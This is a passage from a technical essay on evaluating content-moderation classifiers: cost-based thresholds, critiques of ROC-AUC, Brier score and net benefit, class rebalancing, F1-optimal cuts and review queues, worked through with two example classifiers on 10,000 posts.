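The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs. It is 0.5 when the costs are equal, and 1/21, or about 0.048, when a wrongful flag costs a twentieth as much as a miss.

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives a more general rule, in which correct decisions can also have costs. $C_{\text{flag}}$ is then the extra cost of flagging a kept post instead of leaving it alone, and $C_{\text{miss}}$ is the extra cost of leaving up an offending post instead of flagging it. Suppose reading a flagged post costs a moderation team 1 and leaving up an offending post costs 20. The reading cost applies whether or not the flag was right, so $C_{\text{flag}}$ is 1, $C_{\text{miss}}$ is 20 − 1 = 19, and the threshold is 1/20.

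People can easily get such costs wrong by measuring them from different starting points. Elkan found this mistake in the cost table of a well-known German loan dataset. The table listed a cost of 0 for refusing a customer who would have defaulted and 1 for refusing one who would have repaid. The bank has the same amount of money after either refusal, so the two entries should be equal.

### The worked example in costs

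Here are classifiers S and K again on 10,000 posts, 300 of them removed, each at its cheapest threshold. A missed removal costs 1.

| Cost of a wrongful flag | Classifier | Posts flagged | Missed removals | Wrongful flags | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | S | 130 | 205 | 36 | 241 |
| 1 | K | 184 | 165 | 49 | 214 |
| 1/20 | S | 1,152 | 57 | 909 | 102 |
| 1/20 | K | 184 | 165 | 49 | 167 |

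Flagging nothing would cost 300 in either case. When both kinds of error cost the same, K has the lower total cost, as its higher macro-F1 suggests. When wrongful flags have a low cost, S can use a much lower threshold and find most of the remaining offending posts. K can't do the same without flagging about 58 kept posts for each additional removed post it finds below its top group.

K has the lower total error cost if a wrongful flag costs between about 0.22 and 2 times as much as a miss. Outside that range, S has the lower cost. This holds even when wrongful flags are very costly, because nearly all of the few posts S ranks highest were removed.

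### Hand's objection to ROC-AUC

Often nobody knows the cost ratio when a classifier is tested. One solution is to average the cost over many possible ratios. *Measuring classifier performance* (Hand, 2009) showed that ROC-AUC can be read as such an average, but one that weights the ratios differently for each classifier.

To see how, scale the costs so that a wrongful flag costs $c$ and a miss costs $1-c$. By the rule above, $c$ is also the best threshold for calibrated scores. Let $R(c)$ be the expected cost per post at that threshold. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, write Hand's result as

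$$\text{ROC-AUC} = 1-\frac{1}{2\pi(1-\pi)}\,\mathbb{E}\big[R(c)\big]$$

where the average takes $c$ from the classifier's own calibrated scores. If a classifier gives many posts a score near 0.01, its ROC-AUC puts a lot of weight on the assumption that $c$ is near 0.01.

For K, 98 per cent of posts are in the lower group and have the same calibrated score, about 0.017. So 98 per cent of the weight in K's average falls on the single assumption that a miss is about 58 times as bad as a wrongful flag. For S, half of the weight falls on assumptions that a miss is more than about 330 times as bad. The weights differ between the two classifiers, even though how bad a missed threat is doesn't depend on which classifier missed it. Hand compares this to measuring one person in inches and another in centimetres, then deciding who is taller from the numbers alone.

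Hand's alternative, the H measure, uses the same weights for every classifier. Researchers with a view about the costs should use their own weights. For everyone else, he suggests a Beta(2,2) distribution, which peaks at equal costs and falls to zero at the extremes. He admits this choice is arbitrary. *A better Beta for the H measure of classification performance* (2012) later proposed an asymmetric default for unbalanced classes.

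Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011), in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*, reply that the inconsistency comes from Hand's assumption that users always choose the best threshold. Users may not know how to find it, and the best threshold on one sample may not be the best on the next. Suppose instead that the threshold is the score of a randomly chosen post and that all values of $c$ are equally likely. If the two costs now add up to 2, so that equal costs give the ordinary error rate, the expected cost per post is

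$$2\pi(1-\pi)(1-\text{ROC-AUC}) + \frac{\pi^2+(1-\pi)^2}{2}$$

The weights are now the same for all classifiers, and a higher ROC-AUC always means a lower expected cost.

This makes ROC-AUC consistent, but it describes a strange platform, where the chosen threshold flags half of all posts on average. In the worked example, the expected cost is 0.474 for S, 0.487 for K and only 0.03 for a program that flags nothing. Flach and colleagues prefer a version that gives the two classes equal total weight, which puts S at 0.28, K at 0.39 and flagging nothing at 0.5. Those figures look more sensible, but only because each removed post now counts 32 times as much as a kept one. People do choose imperfect thresholds, but rarely without any regard to costs.

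Neither argument affects the ordinary use of ROC-AUC as a measure of ranking. Flach and colleagues point out that, used this way, it applies the same standard to every classifier. Hand's objection matters when someone takes a higher ROC-AUC as evidence that a classifier will do less harm.

### Independent decisions and fixed quotas

Hand later conceded, in *When is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve* (Hand and Anagnostopoulos, 2013), that ROC-AUC does treat classifiers alike when the user selects a fixed share of cases, as in a screening programme with limited places. Whether a case is selected then depends on how the others score, so it makes sense for different classifiers to have different thresholds. But ROC-AUC still treats every share as equally likely, which Hand and Anagnostopoulos think is seldom appropriate. For a moderation team, that would mean being as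 likely to read 90 per cent of the platform's posts as 1 per cent.

Flores and colleagues turn this distinction into a guide for choosing measures:

| | Independent decisions | Fixed quota |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold or quota known | Net benefit; accuracy if both errors cost the same | Precision or recall among the selected posts |
| Threshold or quota uncertain | Brier score, log loss | ROC-AUC, precision-recall area |

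When a system removes posts automatically, deleting one post doesn't affect whether it should delete the next, so the cost ratio alone should set the threshold. By contrast, a review queue of fixed length is a quota, because a post gets in only if it outscores others.

With a quota, the cost ratio drops out of the comparison. Suppose a team always reads $q$ posts, the platform has $P$ offending posts, and the classifier puts $TP$ of them in the queue. The total cost is

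$$c\,(q-TP) + (1-c)(P-TP) = cq + (1-c)P - TP$$

Only $TP$ on the right differs between classifiers, so the errors do the least harm with the classifier that puts the most offending posts in the queue. K is still the better choice for a queue of 184 posts, but S is better if the team reads 1,000, because it finds about 235 offending posts and K finds about 149. For a given queue size, people should choose the same classifier even if they disagree completely about the relative harm of the two errors.

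Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026), in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, tested classifiers on 540,000 tweets from a single day in 2022. Native speakers annotated the tweets and found about 0.29 per cent of them hateful. No threshold gave both high precision and high recall in any of the eight languages, so automatic removal would either delete many harmless tweets or leave up much of the hate. But about half of the hateful tweets were among the 3.2 per cent with the highest scores, so the same classifiers are useful for filling a review queue.

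They also estimated the cost of reviewing that queue. Preventing 80 per cent of exposure to hateful German tweets would cost about $21 million a year, with moderators paid $20 an hour, adjusted for local prices. The largest fine under the German law then in force was €50 million.

These figures show that a quota is fixed only in the short run. A platform that can hire more moderators also has to decide how long the queue should be, and for that it needs to know how much harm a missed post does. Fines give only a rough idea of this, since they depend on what regulators choose to punish and not directly on the harm to users.

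### Net benefit and the Brier score

Net benefit, a measure from medical research, applies when decisions are independent and the cost ratio is known. It counts correct flags and subtracts wrongful ones, weighted by their relative cost:

$$\text{net benefit} = \frac{TP}{n}-\frac{FP}{n}\cdot\frac{c}{1-c}$$

When a wrongful flag is one twentieth as bad as a miss, S has a net benefit of 198 per 10,000 posts and K has 133. Net benefit is the reduction in total cost compared with flagging nothing, where one missed removal counts as 1. Flagging nothing has a total cost of 300, so the total costs in the worked example are 102 for S and 167 for K.

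The Brier score is for cases where the ratio is unknown. It is the mean squared difference between the score and the outcome, with 1 for a removed post and 0 for a kept one, so lower is better. Its connection to costs isn't obvious, but the calculation is short. A removed post with score $s$ is missed whenever $c$ is above $s$, and each miss costs $1-c$. Averaged over all values of $c$ from 0 to 1, its cost is

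$$\int_s^1 (1-c)\,dc = \frac{(1-s)^2}{2}$$

For a kept post, the same calculation gives $s^2/2$. The Brier score is therefore twice the average cost when all values of $c$ are equally likely. (Flores and colleagues omit the factor of two from their theorem, although their proof produces it, but this doesn't affect rankings.) Unlike ROC-AUC, the Brier score gets worse when scores are poorly calibrated, because the user then sets the wrong threshold.

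Critics object that much of this range is irrelevant in practice. Flores and colleagues illustrate the problem with simulated medical tests for a disease that affects 20 per cent of patients. A highly specific test, which raises few false alarms, had a Brier score of 0.14, much better than the 0.41 of a highly sensitive test. But at a threshold of 5 per cent, which suits a serious disease with a mild treatment, the sensitive test had a net benefit of 0.17, higher than the specific test's 0.10.

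Their solution is to average only over plausible values of $c$, from $a$ to $b$, which takes little extra work. To find the average cost, one first raises any score below $a$ to $a$, lowers any score above $b$ to $b$, and computes the Brier score. One then does the same with the true outcomes in place of the scores, subtracts the second result from the first, and divides the difference by $2(b-a)$.

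They tried this on data about breast cancer risk, where recommended thresholds for preventive treatment range from 1.66 to 3 per cent. Of the four models, one trained with emphasis on a threshold of 2 per cent had the worst ordinary Brier score, 0.0415 against 0.0263 for the others. But it had the lowest average cost within the recommended range.

For S and K the choice of range decides the result. The table shows the average cost per 10,000 posts if both classifiers are calibrated and the costs of one miss and one wrongful flag add up to 1:

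| Costs included in the average | S | K |
|---|---|---|
| All values of $c$ equally (half the Brier score) | 97 | 99 |
| All values of $c$, with Hand's Beta(2,2) weights | 108 | 104 |
| Wrongful flag costs 1/20 to 1/5 of a miss | 126 | 153 |
| Wrongful flag costs 1/2 of a miss to the same as a miss | 133 | 116 |

The two general-purpose averages rank the classifiers in opposite orders, and both differences are small. Each average combines situations where S is clearly better with situations where K is. The results are much clearer over the narrower ranges, but someone has to choose the range.

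Few researchers use these measures. Flores and colleagues used a language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, to read 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences. Among papers with binary classifiers, 55.8 per cent at the machine-learning conference ICML and 61.3 per cent at FAccT, which covers fairness and accountability, reported accuracy. At CHIL, a conference on machine learning in health, 78.8 per cent reported ROC-AUC. Fewer than 15 per cent of papers used the Brier score or log loss, a related measure that gives more weight to extreme cost ratios.

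The researchers argue that this is a mismatch, because most real uses involve independent decisions and uncertain thresholds. The counts are probably sound for the common measures, which they spot-checked in a handful of papers. The evidence for the mismatch is weaker. A second model classified most uses as independent decisions, but the researchers left those results out of their summary because the task required more complex reasoning.

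### Who sets the costs

Errors are hard to weigh because platforms don't publish how bad they think a missed post or a wrongful flag is. Tonneau and colleagues describe the moderation information that platforms do release as partial and sometimes misleading. Even if a platform wanted to publish its weights, its users, advertisers and regulators would disagree about them.

In *How do you feel?*, Lammerts, Lippmann and colleagues (2023) asked 160 users, including a pilot group, to judge a fictional platform's decisions on 40 tweets. Participants who used an open-ended scale gave wrongful flags an average value of −16.7 and missed hate speech −28.1. The researchers write that people minded wrongful flags more, but by these figures they minded missed hate speech more.

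Which error is worse also depends on whether correct decisions count. The same people valued correctly leaving a harmless tweet alone at 36.3, but correctly flagging a hateful one at only 18.2. Under Elkan's general rule, the penalty is then $36.3+16.7=53.0$ for a wrongful flag and $18.2+28.1=46.3$ for a miss, so the wrongful flag is slightly worse. The best threshold is 0.37 if only errors count and 0.53 if correct decisions count too. A survey of this size can't settle which error is worse, but it shows that even a direct question about penalties leaves room for interpretation.

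Giving every miss the same weight is also a problem, because a threat that a million people see probably does more harm than one that ten people see. Tonneau and colleagues therefore ranked tweets in their simulated review queue by a combination of predicted hatefulness and early engagement. The measures discussed so far count every removed post equally, and so does the cost formula unless each post has its own weight.

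Defenders of cost-based measures reply that leaving costs out doesn't avoid the problem, because every other measure of decisions still implies a relative weight for the two kinds of error. *Beyond Hate* (2026), a study of moderation for posts that combine text and images, notes that over-moderation and missed harm have different consequences. It compares the two error rates separately, but one of its two main measures is accuracy, which treats both errors as equally bad. Macro-F1 also implies a relative weight, and for S that weight changed with the threshold. Nobody chose these weights, and few readers of a results table would know about them.

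This answers anyone who thinks macro-F1 is neutral, but it leaves open which costs a researcher should use. Often she won't need an exact figure. To choose between S and K, she only needs to know whether a wrongful flag costs more or less than about 0.22 times as much as a miss, provided it costs no more than twice as much as a miss. Both readings of the survey by Lammerts and colleagues fall in the range where K has the lower cost, although they disagree about which error is worse. The person saving Weibo posts is just as clearly better off with S. A paper could print each classifier's lowest cost at a few ratios of wrongful-flag cost to miss cost, such as 1, 1/5 and 1/20, and let readers use the one closest to their own situation. At 1/5, the costs are 170 for S and 175 for K, so a platform near that ratio would lose little by choosing either.

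## How the threshold is chosen, and what that does to a comparison

The cost comparison used the lowest-cost threshold for each classifier, S and K. Thresholds are rarely chosen this carefully in published comparisons, yet changing only the threshold can move S's macro-F1 from 0.60 to 0.75. Anyone who compares classifiers by their decisions therefore has to settle whether the threshold is part of the model being evaluated.

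People who favour macro-F1 tend to treat the threshold as part of the classifier being evaluated, and people who favour ROC-AUC tend not to. The threshold may need to differ between models, since a score of 0.3 from one network needn't mean the same as 0.3 from another, but the rule for choosing it can be the same for all of them. Ideally, that rule follows from how the platform will use the classifier.

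### Rules in use

The default threshold of 0.5 needs no extra data. It is the best choice if scores are calibrated and both kinds of error do equal harm.

Another common rule is to try every threshold on validation data (labelled posts used for neither training nor the final test) and keep the one with the highest F1 or macro-F1. This works if the validation and test posts have the same prevalence and the chosen measure is what the platform cares about.

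A platform that deletes posts automatically may set a minimum precision, such as 0.9, and use the lowest threshold that meets it. This limits the share of deletions that are mistakes but doesn't limit misses. Or it may flag a fixed share of posts, perhaps the 3 per cent that moderators have removed in the past. Then only the order of the scores matters, so they needn't be calibrated, but the system flags the same share on a quiet day as during a coordinated attack. A threshold set by the capacity of human reviewers works the same way, except that the number of posts flagged depends on how many reviewers are on duty.

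The table below shows how these rules affect S and K on the usual 10,000 posts, 300 of which were removed. The second column gives S's threshold as a calibrated probability.

| Rule | Cut, S | Posts flagged, S | Precision, S | Recall, S | Macro-F1, S | Macro-F1, K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 on calibrated scores | 0.50 | 130 | 0.73 | 0.32 | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| 0.5 after training with balanced class weights | 0.03 | 1,575 | 0.16 | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.77 |
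| Highest macro-F1 | 0.26 | 285 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Precision of at least 0.9 | 0.80 | 44 | 0.90 | 0.13 | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| Flag 3% of posts | 0.24 | 300 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Reviewers read 1,000 posts | 0.06 | 1,000 | 0.24 | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.59 |

K has the higher macro-F1 under the first three rules and S has the higher macro-F1 under the last three, although each classifier ranks the posts the same way throughout. K's precision never exceeds about 0.74, so it flags nothing under the precision rule. Flagging as many posts as moderators removed works well for S, but it makes K flag about 116 more posts from the lower group, only two of which moderators had removed.

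The precision rule is also more lenient than it looks. S's 44 flags are 90 per cent correct on average, but the lowest-scoring of them has only an 80 per cent chance of being a removed post.

Real models show the same spread. Nikolopoulos set the threshold of one credit-default model in three ways. Matching a historical cutoff gave 0.05, assuming that staff could process at most 3 per cent of cases gave 0.46, and using a cost ratio of 1 to 20 gave 0.01.

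### What class weights do to a cut at 0.5

When removed posts are rare, researchers often train with class weights, which make an error on a removed post count for more. Inverse-frequency weights give the two classes equal total weight. If 3 per cent of posts are removed, each removed post then counts as much as 32.3 kept ones.

Let $p$ be the probability that moderators removed a post with a given text, and let $w$ be the weight of a removed post relative to a kept one. In the weighted training data, the odds of removal are $w$ times as high, so a model that fits those data well gives the post a score $q$ with

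$$\frac{q}{1-q} = w\cdot\frac{p}{1-p}$$

For inverse-frequency weights, $w = (1-\pi)/\pi$. Setting $q = 0.5$ makes the left side 1, so $p/(1-p) = \pi/(1-\pi)$, and $p = \pi$. A threshold of 0.5 on the weighted scale is therefore equivalent to a threshold of $\pi$, the prevalence, on the unweighted scale.

In the first two rows of the table, with a cut at 0.5, class weights lower S's macro-F1 by 0.11 without changing how it ranks the posts. K's decisions don't change, because the weights raise the score of its lower group only from 0.017 to 0.36, still below the cut. K's lead over S grows from 0.06 to 0.17 only because of where 0.5 falls among the scores. Class weights therefore also matter when interpreting the Weibo comparison.

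To undo the weights, solve the equation for $p$:

$$p = \frac{q}{q + w(1-q)}$$

With $w = 32.3$, a score of 0.9 becomes a probability of 0.22. In a logistic regression, the same correction subtracts $\ln w$, here 3.48, from the constant $b$. The correction also works after random undersampling, which discards some of the kept posts before training. If a tenth of the kept posts remain, $w$ is 10. *Logistic Regression for Massive Data with Rare Events* (2020) shows that undersampling leaves the slopes of a logistic regression unbiased in large samples, so only the constant needs correcting. Correcting the constant also gives more precise coefficient estimates than weighting the remaining examples to undo the sampling.

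### Ranking and calibration after rebalancing

A simulation study by van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022), *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, helps show how closely real models follow this arithmetic. They simulated 24 situations with 2,000 runs each and trained logistic regressions on the original data and on three rebalanced versions. One version randomly dropped cases from the common class (undersampling), one randomly duplicated cases from the rare class, and one used SMOTE, which creates artificial rare cases by interpolating between real ones.

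Rebalancing never raised the median ROC-AUC, but it inflated the probabilities by almost exactly the amount the formula predicts. One measure of this is the calibration intercept, the constant added to a model's log-odds to make its predictions right on average. When 1 per cent of cases were positive, the median intercept after rebalancing was −4.5 or lower, and $\ln w$ is 4.6. At 10 per cent it was −2.1 or lower, and $\ln w$ is 2.2. Refitting the constant on the original data brought nearly all of the median intercepts back to between −0.07 and 0.03. This didn't fully correct the probabilities, because SMOTE and duplication also made them too extreme.

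The same researchers predicted which ovarian tumours were malignant in 3,369 patients, 20 per cent of whom had a malignancy. With a threshold of 0.5, the ordinary model found about 30 per cent of the malignant tumours in the test set. Rebalancing raised that to around 70 per cent but also caused more false alarms. Lowering the ordinary model's threshold to 0.19 had the same two effects.

Results on larger medical datasets are similar. In *Tipping the Balance*, Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026) retrained models for ten clinical problems covering more than 600,000 patients. The three kinds of rebalancing lowered ROC-AUC by 0.002 to 0.01 and raised the Brier score by 0.029 to 0.080, a large change for a score that is often below 0.1 when positives are rare.

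Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues (2026), in *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic*, show that a measure that uses a fixed threshold can make rebalancing look better than it is. In their benchmark, SMOTE beat no rebalancing in 83.5 per cent of comparisons on G-mean, the geometric mean of the true positive and true negative rates, but in only 49.7 per cent on ROC-AUC. With random forests and gradient boosting, tuning the threshold without rebalancing beat SMOTE on G-mean by about 0.04, so most of SMOTE's apparent benefit probably came from effectively shifting the threshold.

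There are exceptions in both directions. Intharah and colleagues also describe a benchmark by Kovács on 104 datasets, in which SMOTE raised the average ROC-AUC of a single decision tree from 0.812 to 0.881, so weak learners may rank better after rebalancing. Some models hardly react to class weights. In *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, Liu (2026) tested tree ensembles on five datasets and measured expected calibration error, the average gap between predicted and actual frequencies. Class weights raised it only from 0.052 to 0.058, while undersampling raised it to 0.186. Class weights probably had little effect because these ensembles fit their training data closely, and weights don't change a tree's predictions where its final groups contain only one class. A large neural network that fits its training posts almost perfectly might behave similarly, so it is safer to check a corrected score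 against actual removals than to rely on the formula alone.

Liu also found that the formula corrected the distortion caused by undersampling but not by SMOTE, because SMOTE's artificial cases change what the rare class looks like as well as how common it is. Fitting a new mapping from scores to probabilities on held-out data cut the calibration error after SMOTE from 0.061 to 0.021.

For abusive language, the evidence is less clear. In *A Study of the Class Imbalance Problem in Abusive Language Detection*, Zhang, Hangya and Fraser (2024) fine-tuned BERT on eight datasets with and without such remedies. Average macro-F1 was 74.0 per cent without any remedy and 74.6 with the best one, and many results varied by a point or more between training runs. One remedy, threshold-moving, divides each class's predicted probability by that class's share of the training data. With two classes, that puts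 the cut at $p = \pi$, the same place as inverse-frequency weights. It would lower S's macro-F1 by 0.11, or 11 points, but on the five two-class datasets the change ranged from a loss of 1.0 points to a gain of 1.4, probably because BERT gave very few posts a score between the prevalence and 0.5. They tuned the settings of their other remedies on validation data but not this threshold, so we can't tell from their results whether a tuned cut would have done better than the remedies.

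### The cut that maximises F1

*Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy, 2014) proves that if scores are calibrated, the best threshold for F1 is half of the highest F1 the classifier can reach.

To see why, let $v$ be the share of all posts that the classifier flags and $TP$ the share that it flags correctly. Then

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{v+\pi}$$

If we flag a few more posts, a share $\delta$ of the total, each with probability $p$ of being a removed one, the numerator grows by $2p\delta$ and the denominator by $\delta$. A fraction rises when the ratio of these two additions is larger than the fraction itself, so $F_1$ rises exactly when $2p > F_1$, or $p > F_1/2$. Removing flags with $p < F_1/2$ raises it for the same reason. At the maximum $F^*$ no such improvement is left, so the classifier flags every post with $p$ above $F^*/2$ and none below it.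 Posts exactly at the cut make no difference. S's best F1 is 0.51, so its best cut is at a probability of 0.26.

For a calibrated classifier, the threshold that maximizes F1 is half the maximum F1, so it is never above 0.5. The default threshold of 0.5 therefore flags too few posts to maximize F1, unless the classifier is perfect or no scores lie between the two thresholds. Liu's results are consistent with this. Recalibrating after SMOTE made the probabilities much better but lowered F1 at 0.5 from 0.546 to 0.511, so a researcher who looked only at that F1 would have rejected the recalibrated probabilities.

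The rule also makes the decision about each post depend on the others in its batch. Lipton and colleagues give the example of a case with a 0.1 probability of being positive. If that is the highest probability in the batch, the rule flags the case. In a large batch where all the others have a probability of 0.5, the best F1 is about 2/3, so the threshold is about 1/3 and the rule doesn't flag it. A threshold based on how harmful each type of error is would treat the case the same way in both batches.

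An uninformative classifier that gives every post a score equal to the prevalence, $\pi$, gets its best F1 by flagging every post. Flagging everything yields an F1 of $2\pi/(1+\pi)$. The cut is half of that, $\pi/(1+\pi)$, which is slightly below $\pi$, so every post scores above it. At 3 per cent prevalence, the score is 0.030 and the cut is 0.029.

Nobody would run such a classifier by itself, but an average over many labels can conceal one. Lipton and colleagues assigned subject headings from a list of 26,853 to biomedical articles and chose thresholds to maximise the average F1 over all headings, a different quantity also called macro-F1. The model had almost no information for several rare headings, including "Platypus", yet the chosen thresholds assigned these headings to more than a third of the test articles. A moderation system with a separate yes-or-no label for each kind of harm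 could over-assign its rarest labels in the same way.

### The cut that maximises two-class macro-F1

Macro-F1 over removed and kept posts also counts the F1 of the kept class, which changes the best cut. Lipton and colleagues don't cover this case, but we can derive the answer with the same step. Write $F_1$ for the F1 of the removed class and $F_0$ for that of the kept class, and let $TN$ be the share of all posts that the classifier correctly leaves alone:

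$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{v+\pi}, \qquad F_0 = \frac{2\,TN}{2-v-\pi}$$

Flagging a small extra share $\delta$ of posts with probability $p$ raises $TP$ by $p\delta$, lowers $TN$ by $(1-p)\delta$ and raises $v$ by $\delta$. To first order, the two F1 values change by

$$\Delta F_1 = \frac{2p-F_1}{v+\pi}\,\delta, \qquad \Delta F_0 = \frac{F_0-2(1-p)}{2-v-\pi}\,\delta$$

At the best threshold, the two changes cancel. Setting their sum to zero and solving for $p$ gives

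$$p = \frac{2-\pi-v}{2}\cdot\frac{F_1}{2} \;+\; \frac{\pi+v}{2}\left(1-\frac{F_0}{2}\right)$$

This is a weighted average of two thresholds. The first, $F_1/2$, is the best threshold for the removed class alone. The second, $1-F_0/2$, is the best threshold for the kept class alone, by the same half-F1 rule with the classes swapped. When few posts are removed or flagged, nearly all the weight is on the first.

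For S at a threshold of 2.2, $v$ is 0.0285, $F_1$ is 0.513 and $F_0$ is 0.985, so

$$p = 0.971\times 0.256 + 0.029\times 0.507 \approx 0.264$$

That corresponds to a threshold of 2.21, almost the same as the threshold for the removed class's F1. On a balanced test set with symmetrical errors, the formula gives 0.5, as expected.

Macro-F1 also avoids the odd result for a classifier that has learned nothing. Random flagging does best at a rate of $\pi$, where $F_1 = \pi$ and $F_0 = 1-\pi$, and the formula gives a threshold of exactly $\pi$. If every post gets the same score, a threshold can only flag all posts or none, and flagging none is far better.

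Both rules give the best threshold only once the best score is known, so they don't replace a search on validation data, but they are useful for checking its result. If a researcher reports a removed-class F1 of 0.5 from calibrated scores with a tuned threshold of 0.6, either the scores are less well calibrated than claimed or the search picked a threshold that scored well by chance.

### Tuning on few removed posts

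Chance peaks are common when the validation set contains few removed posts. In a validation set of 1,000 posts, 30 of them removed, S scores on average 3.5 removed posts and 7.5 kept ones between the thresholds 2.2 and 2.5. These posts determine which of the two thresholds looks better. In about three samples out of ten, this range contains two removed posts or fewer. If everything else is average, 2.5 then looks better, although its true macro-F1 is 0.014 lower than at 2.2, a larger difference than the 0.011 gap between the two Weibo classifiers.

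Lipton and colleagues call this a winner's curse and show that F1 is especially prone to it. They take a classifier with random scores, for which flagging everything is best. If the prevalence is $\pi$, the highest-scoring post has probability $\pi$ of being positive. When it is positive, flagging only that post gives a higher F1 on the validation data than flagging everything, as long as the data contain fewer than about $1/\pi^2$ posts. That limit is about 1,100 posts at 3 per cent prevalence, and nearly seven million for "permission denied" messages on Weibo, where prevalence is about one in 2,600. In their simulations with a million examples per run, tuning usually led to flagging almost nothing when positives were rare enough.

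Tuning the threshold on the test set is worse, because the same chance variation that determines the threshold also raises the reported score. A noisier curve of score against threshold has more chance peaks, so the error can change the ranking of models as well as inflate all their scores. Intharah and colleagues examined 71 studies of methods for imbalanced data and found that 49 per cent chose settings on the data they used for evaluation. A published best F1 over all test thresholds can still usefully describe the curve, provided readers don't mistake it for the score a user would get.

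Averaging the tuned threshold over several random splits of the training data reduces the noise, as does tuning on calibrated scores with only a few candidate thresholds. Neither helps much if there are only a few dozen removed posts. In that case, a paper can at least report how macro-F1 changes over a range of thresholds.

### When prevalence changes

A threshold tuned at one prevalence is seldom the best at another. Nikolopoulos tested this with a model that predicted defaults among 45,000 borrowers, 6.64 per cent of whom defaulted. He kept the model's scores fixed and randomly removed defaulters from the test set until they made up only 0.1 per cent of it. The threshold with the highest F1 rose as defaults became rarer, ranging from 0.16 to 0.71. In the rarest setting, which had only 42 defaulters, the best threshold also varied widely when he resampled the data.

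He takes the drift as a reason to avoid F1, but part of the drift comes from outdated scores. Once most defaulters are gone, a score of 0.71 no longer means a 71 per cent chance of default. If the scores were calibrated at first, the true chance is now about 3 per cent.

The same thing happens to S when prevalence falls from 3 to 0.7 per cent. The threshold that maximises its F1 rises from 0.26 to 0.48 if its probabilities are left uncorrected. If they are corrected for the new prevalence, the threshold falls to 0.17, half of the new best F1 of 0.34. S has a macro-F1 of 0.64 at its old threshold and 0.67 at the new best one.

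The correction for class weights also applies here. It multiplies each post's predicted odds of removal by the new overall odds, $\pi/(1-\pi)$, where $\pi$ is the new prevalence, and divides by the old overall odds. It requires an estimate of $\pi$ and assumes that removed and kept posts each look the same as before.

Validation data can cause the same problem even if nothing changes on the platform. If a researcher tunes the threshold for S on a balanced validation set, then tests it on data where 3 per cent of posts are removed, the chosen threshold is 1.1, the same as with inverse-frequency weights.

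### Scoring a system that includes reviewers

Many platforms let a classifier decide most cases and send the rest to moderators. Kivlichan, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation*, proposed scoring the two together. The classifier decides every comment, moderators review a fixed share $\alpha$ of them, and the measure assumes that their decisions are always right. The accuracy of the combined system is then

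$$\text{combined accuracy} = \text{accuracy of the classifier} + \alpha\cdot\text{review efficiency}$$

where review efficiency is the share of reviewed comments on which the classifier would have been wrong. Because accuracy says little about rare classes, they prefer a combined ROC-AUC, for which they correct the reviewed comments at every threshold and then compute the area as usual.

One study compared two ways to fill the review queue: sending the comments with the highest toxicity scores, or sending the most uncertain ones, whose scores $p$ are nearest 0.5 and which therefore have the largest $p(1-p)$. The researchers trained several versions of BERT on Wikipedia discussions, then tested them on other Wikipedia comments and on comments from about 50 news sites. Reviewing the uncertain comments gave a higher combined ROC-AUC in every comparison. On Wikipedia, switching to uncertainty-based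 review raised it more than any change of model did.

The choice of queue matters most when reviewers have little time. With calibrated scores and a cut at 0.5, S makes 241 errors on 10,000 posts. The 100 most uncertain posts contain about 44 of these errors, while the 100 highest-scoring posts contain only 22. If moderators review 500 posts, either queue contains just over 130 errors because the two queues consist mostly of the same posts.

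For calibrated scores, no review strategy does better on this measure than reviewing the most uncertain posts. A decision at 0.5 is wrong with probability $\min(p, 1-p)$, which puts posts in the same order as $p(1-p)$. Yet Kivlichan and colleagues found that at high review shares, the queue of toxic comments had the better review efficiency. Their scores must therefore have been miscalibrated, and their accuracy figures also suggest this. About 2.5 per cent of the news comments were toxic, so flagging nothing would have been about 97.5 per cent accurate. The standard BERT was 96.3 per cent accurate, which means it flagged far too many comments at 0.5.

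Calibration therefore matters even for a system judged by ROC-AUC. Kivlichan and colleagues also tried focal loss, a training method that gives less weight to easy examples. For the standard BERT on the news comments, it raised ROC-AUC from 0.78 to 0.80 but made the model's uncertainty a poorer guide to its errors. The combined system still tended to do better with focal loss, because the improvement in ranking outweighed the poorer uncertainty estimates.

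Sending the posts scored nearest 0.5 to reviewers also assumes that 0.5 is the right threshold. If missing a harmful post does more harm than wrongly flagging a harmless one, the threshold that minimizes expected harm is below 0.5, and review prevents the most harm for posts scored near that threshold. If the classifier was trained with inverse-frequency weights, posts scored near 0.5 have a chance of removal about equal to the overall removal rate, so reviewers would spend most of their time reading harmless posts.

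Some platforms remove a post only after a moderator approves the removal, so a post scored 0.99 needs review as much as one scored 0.5. For these platforms, Kivlichan and colleagues suggest a queue that mixes toxic and uncertain posts, but they did not test one. The number of offending posts in the queue is the better measure here, as with any fixed quota.

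## Whether the test data resemble the platform

A threshold or review queue chosen on test posts will work on a platform only if the platform's posts are similar. Test sets often contain far more offending posts than users would normally see, because researchers discard most of the posts that moderators left up or collect posts by keyword. ROC-AUC does not change with prevalence alone, which can make it a better guide to performance on the platform but can also hide how many flags will be wrong there.

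### A random day on Twitter

Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *HATEDAY*, tested hate speech detectors on 240,000 random tweets posted within 24 hours in September 2022. They drew 20,000 for each of eight languages and four English-speaking countries, and three annotators labelled every tweet. On average, 0.7 per cent were hateful.

Tonneau and colleagues ran the same kinds of detectors on existing academic datasets and on HateCheck, a collection of test cases for known difficulties. Average precision was 87.2 per cent on HateCheck, 40 per cent on the academic datasets and 9.4 per cent on the random tweets. They conclude that the usual tests greatly overestimate how well detectors work on real social media.

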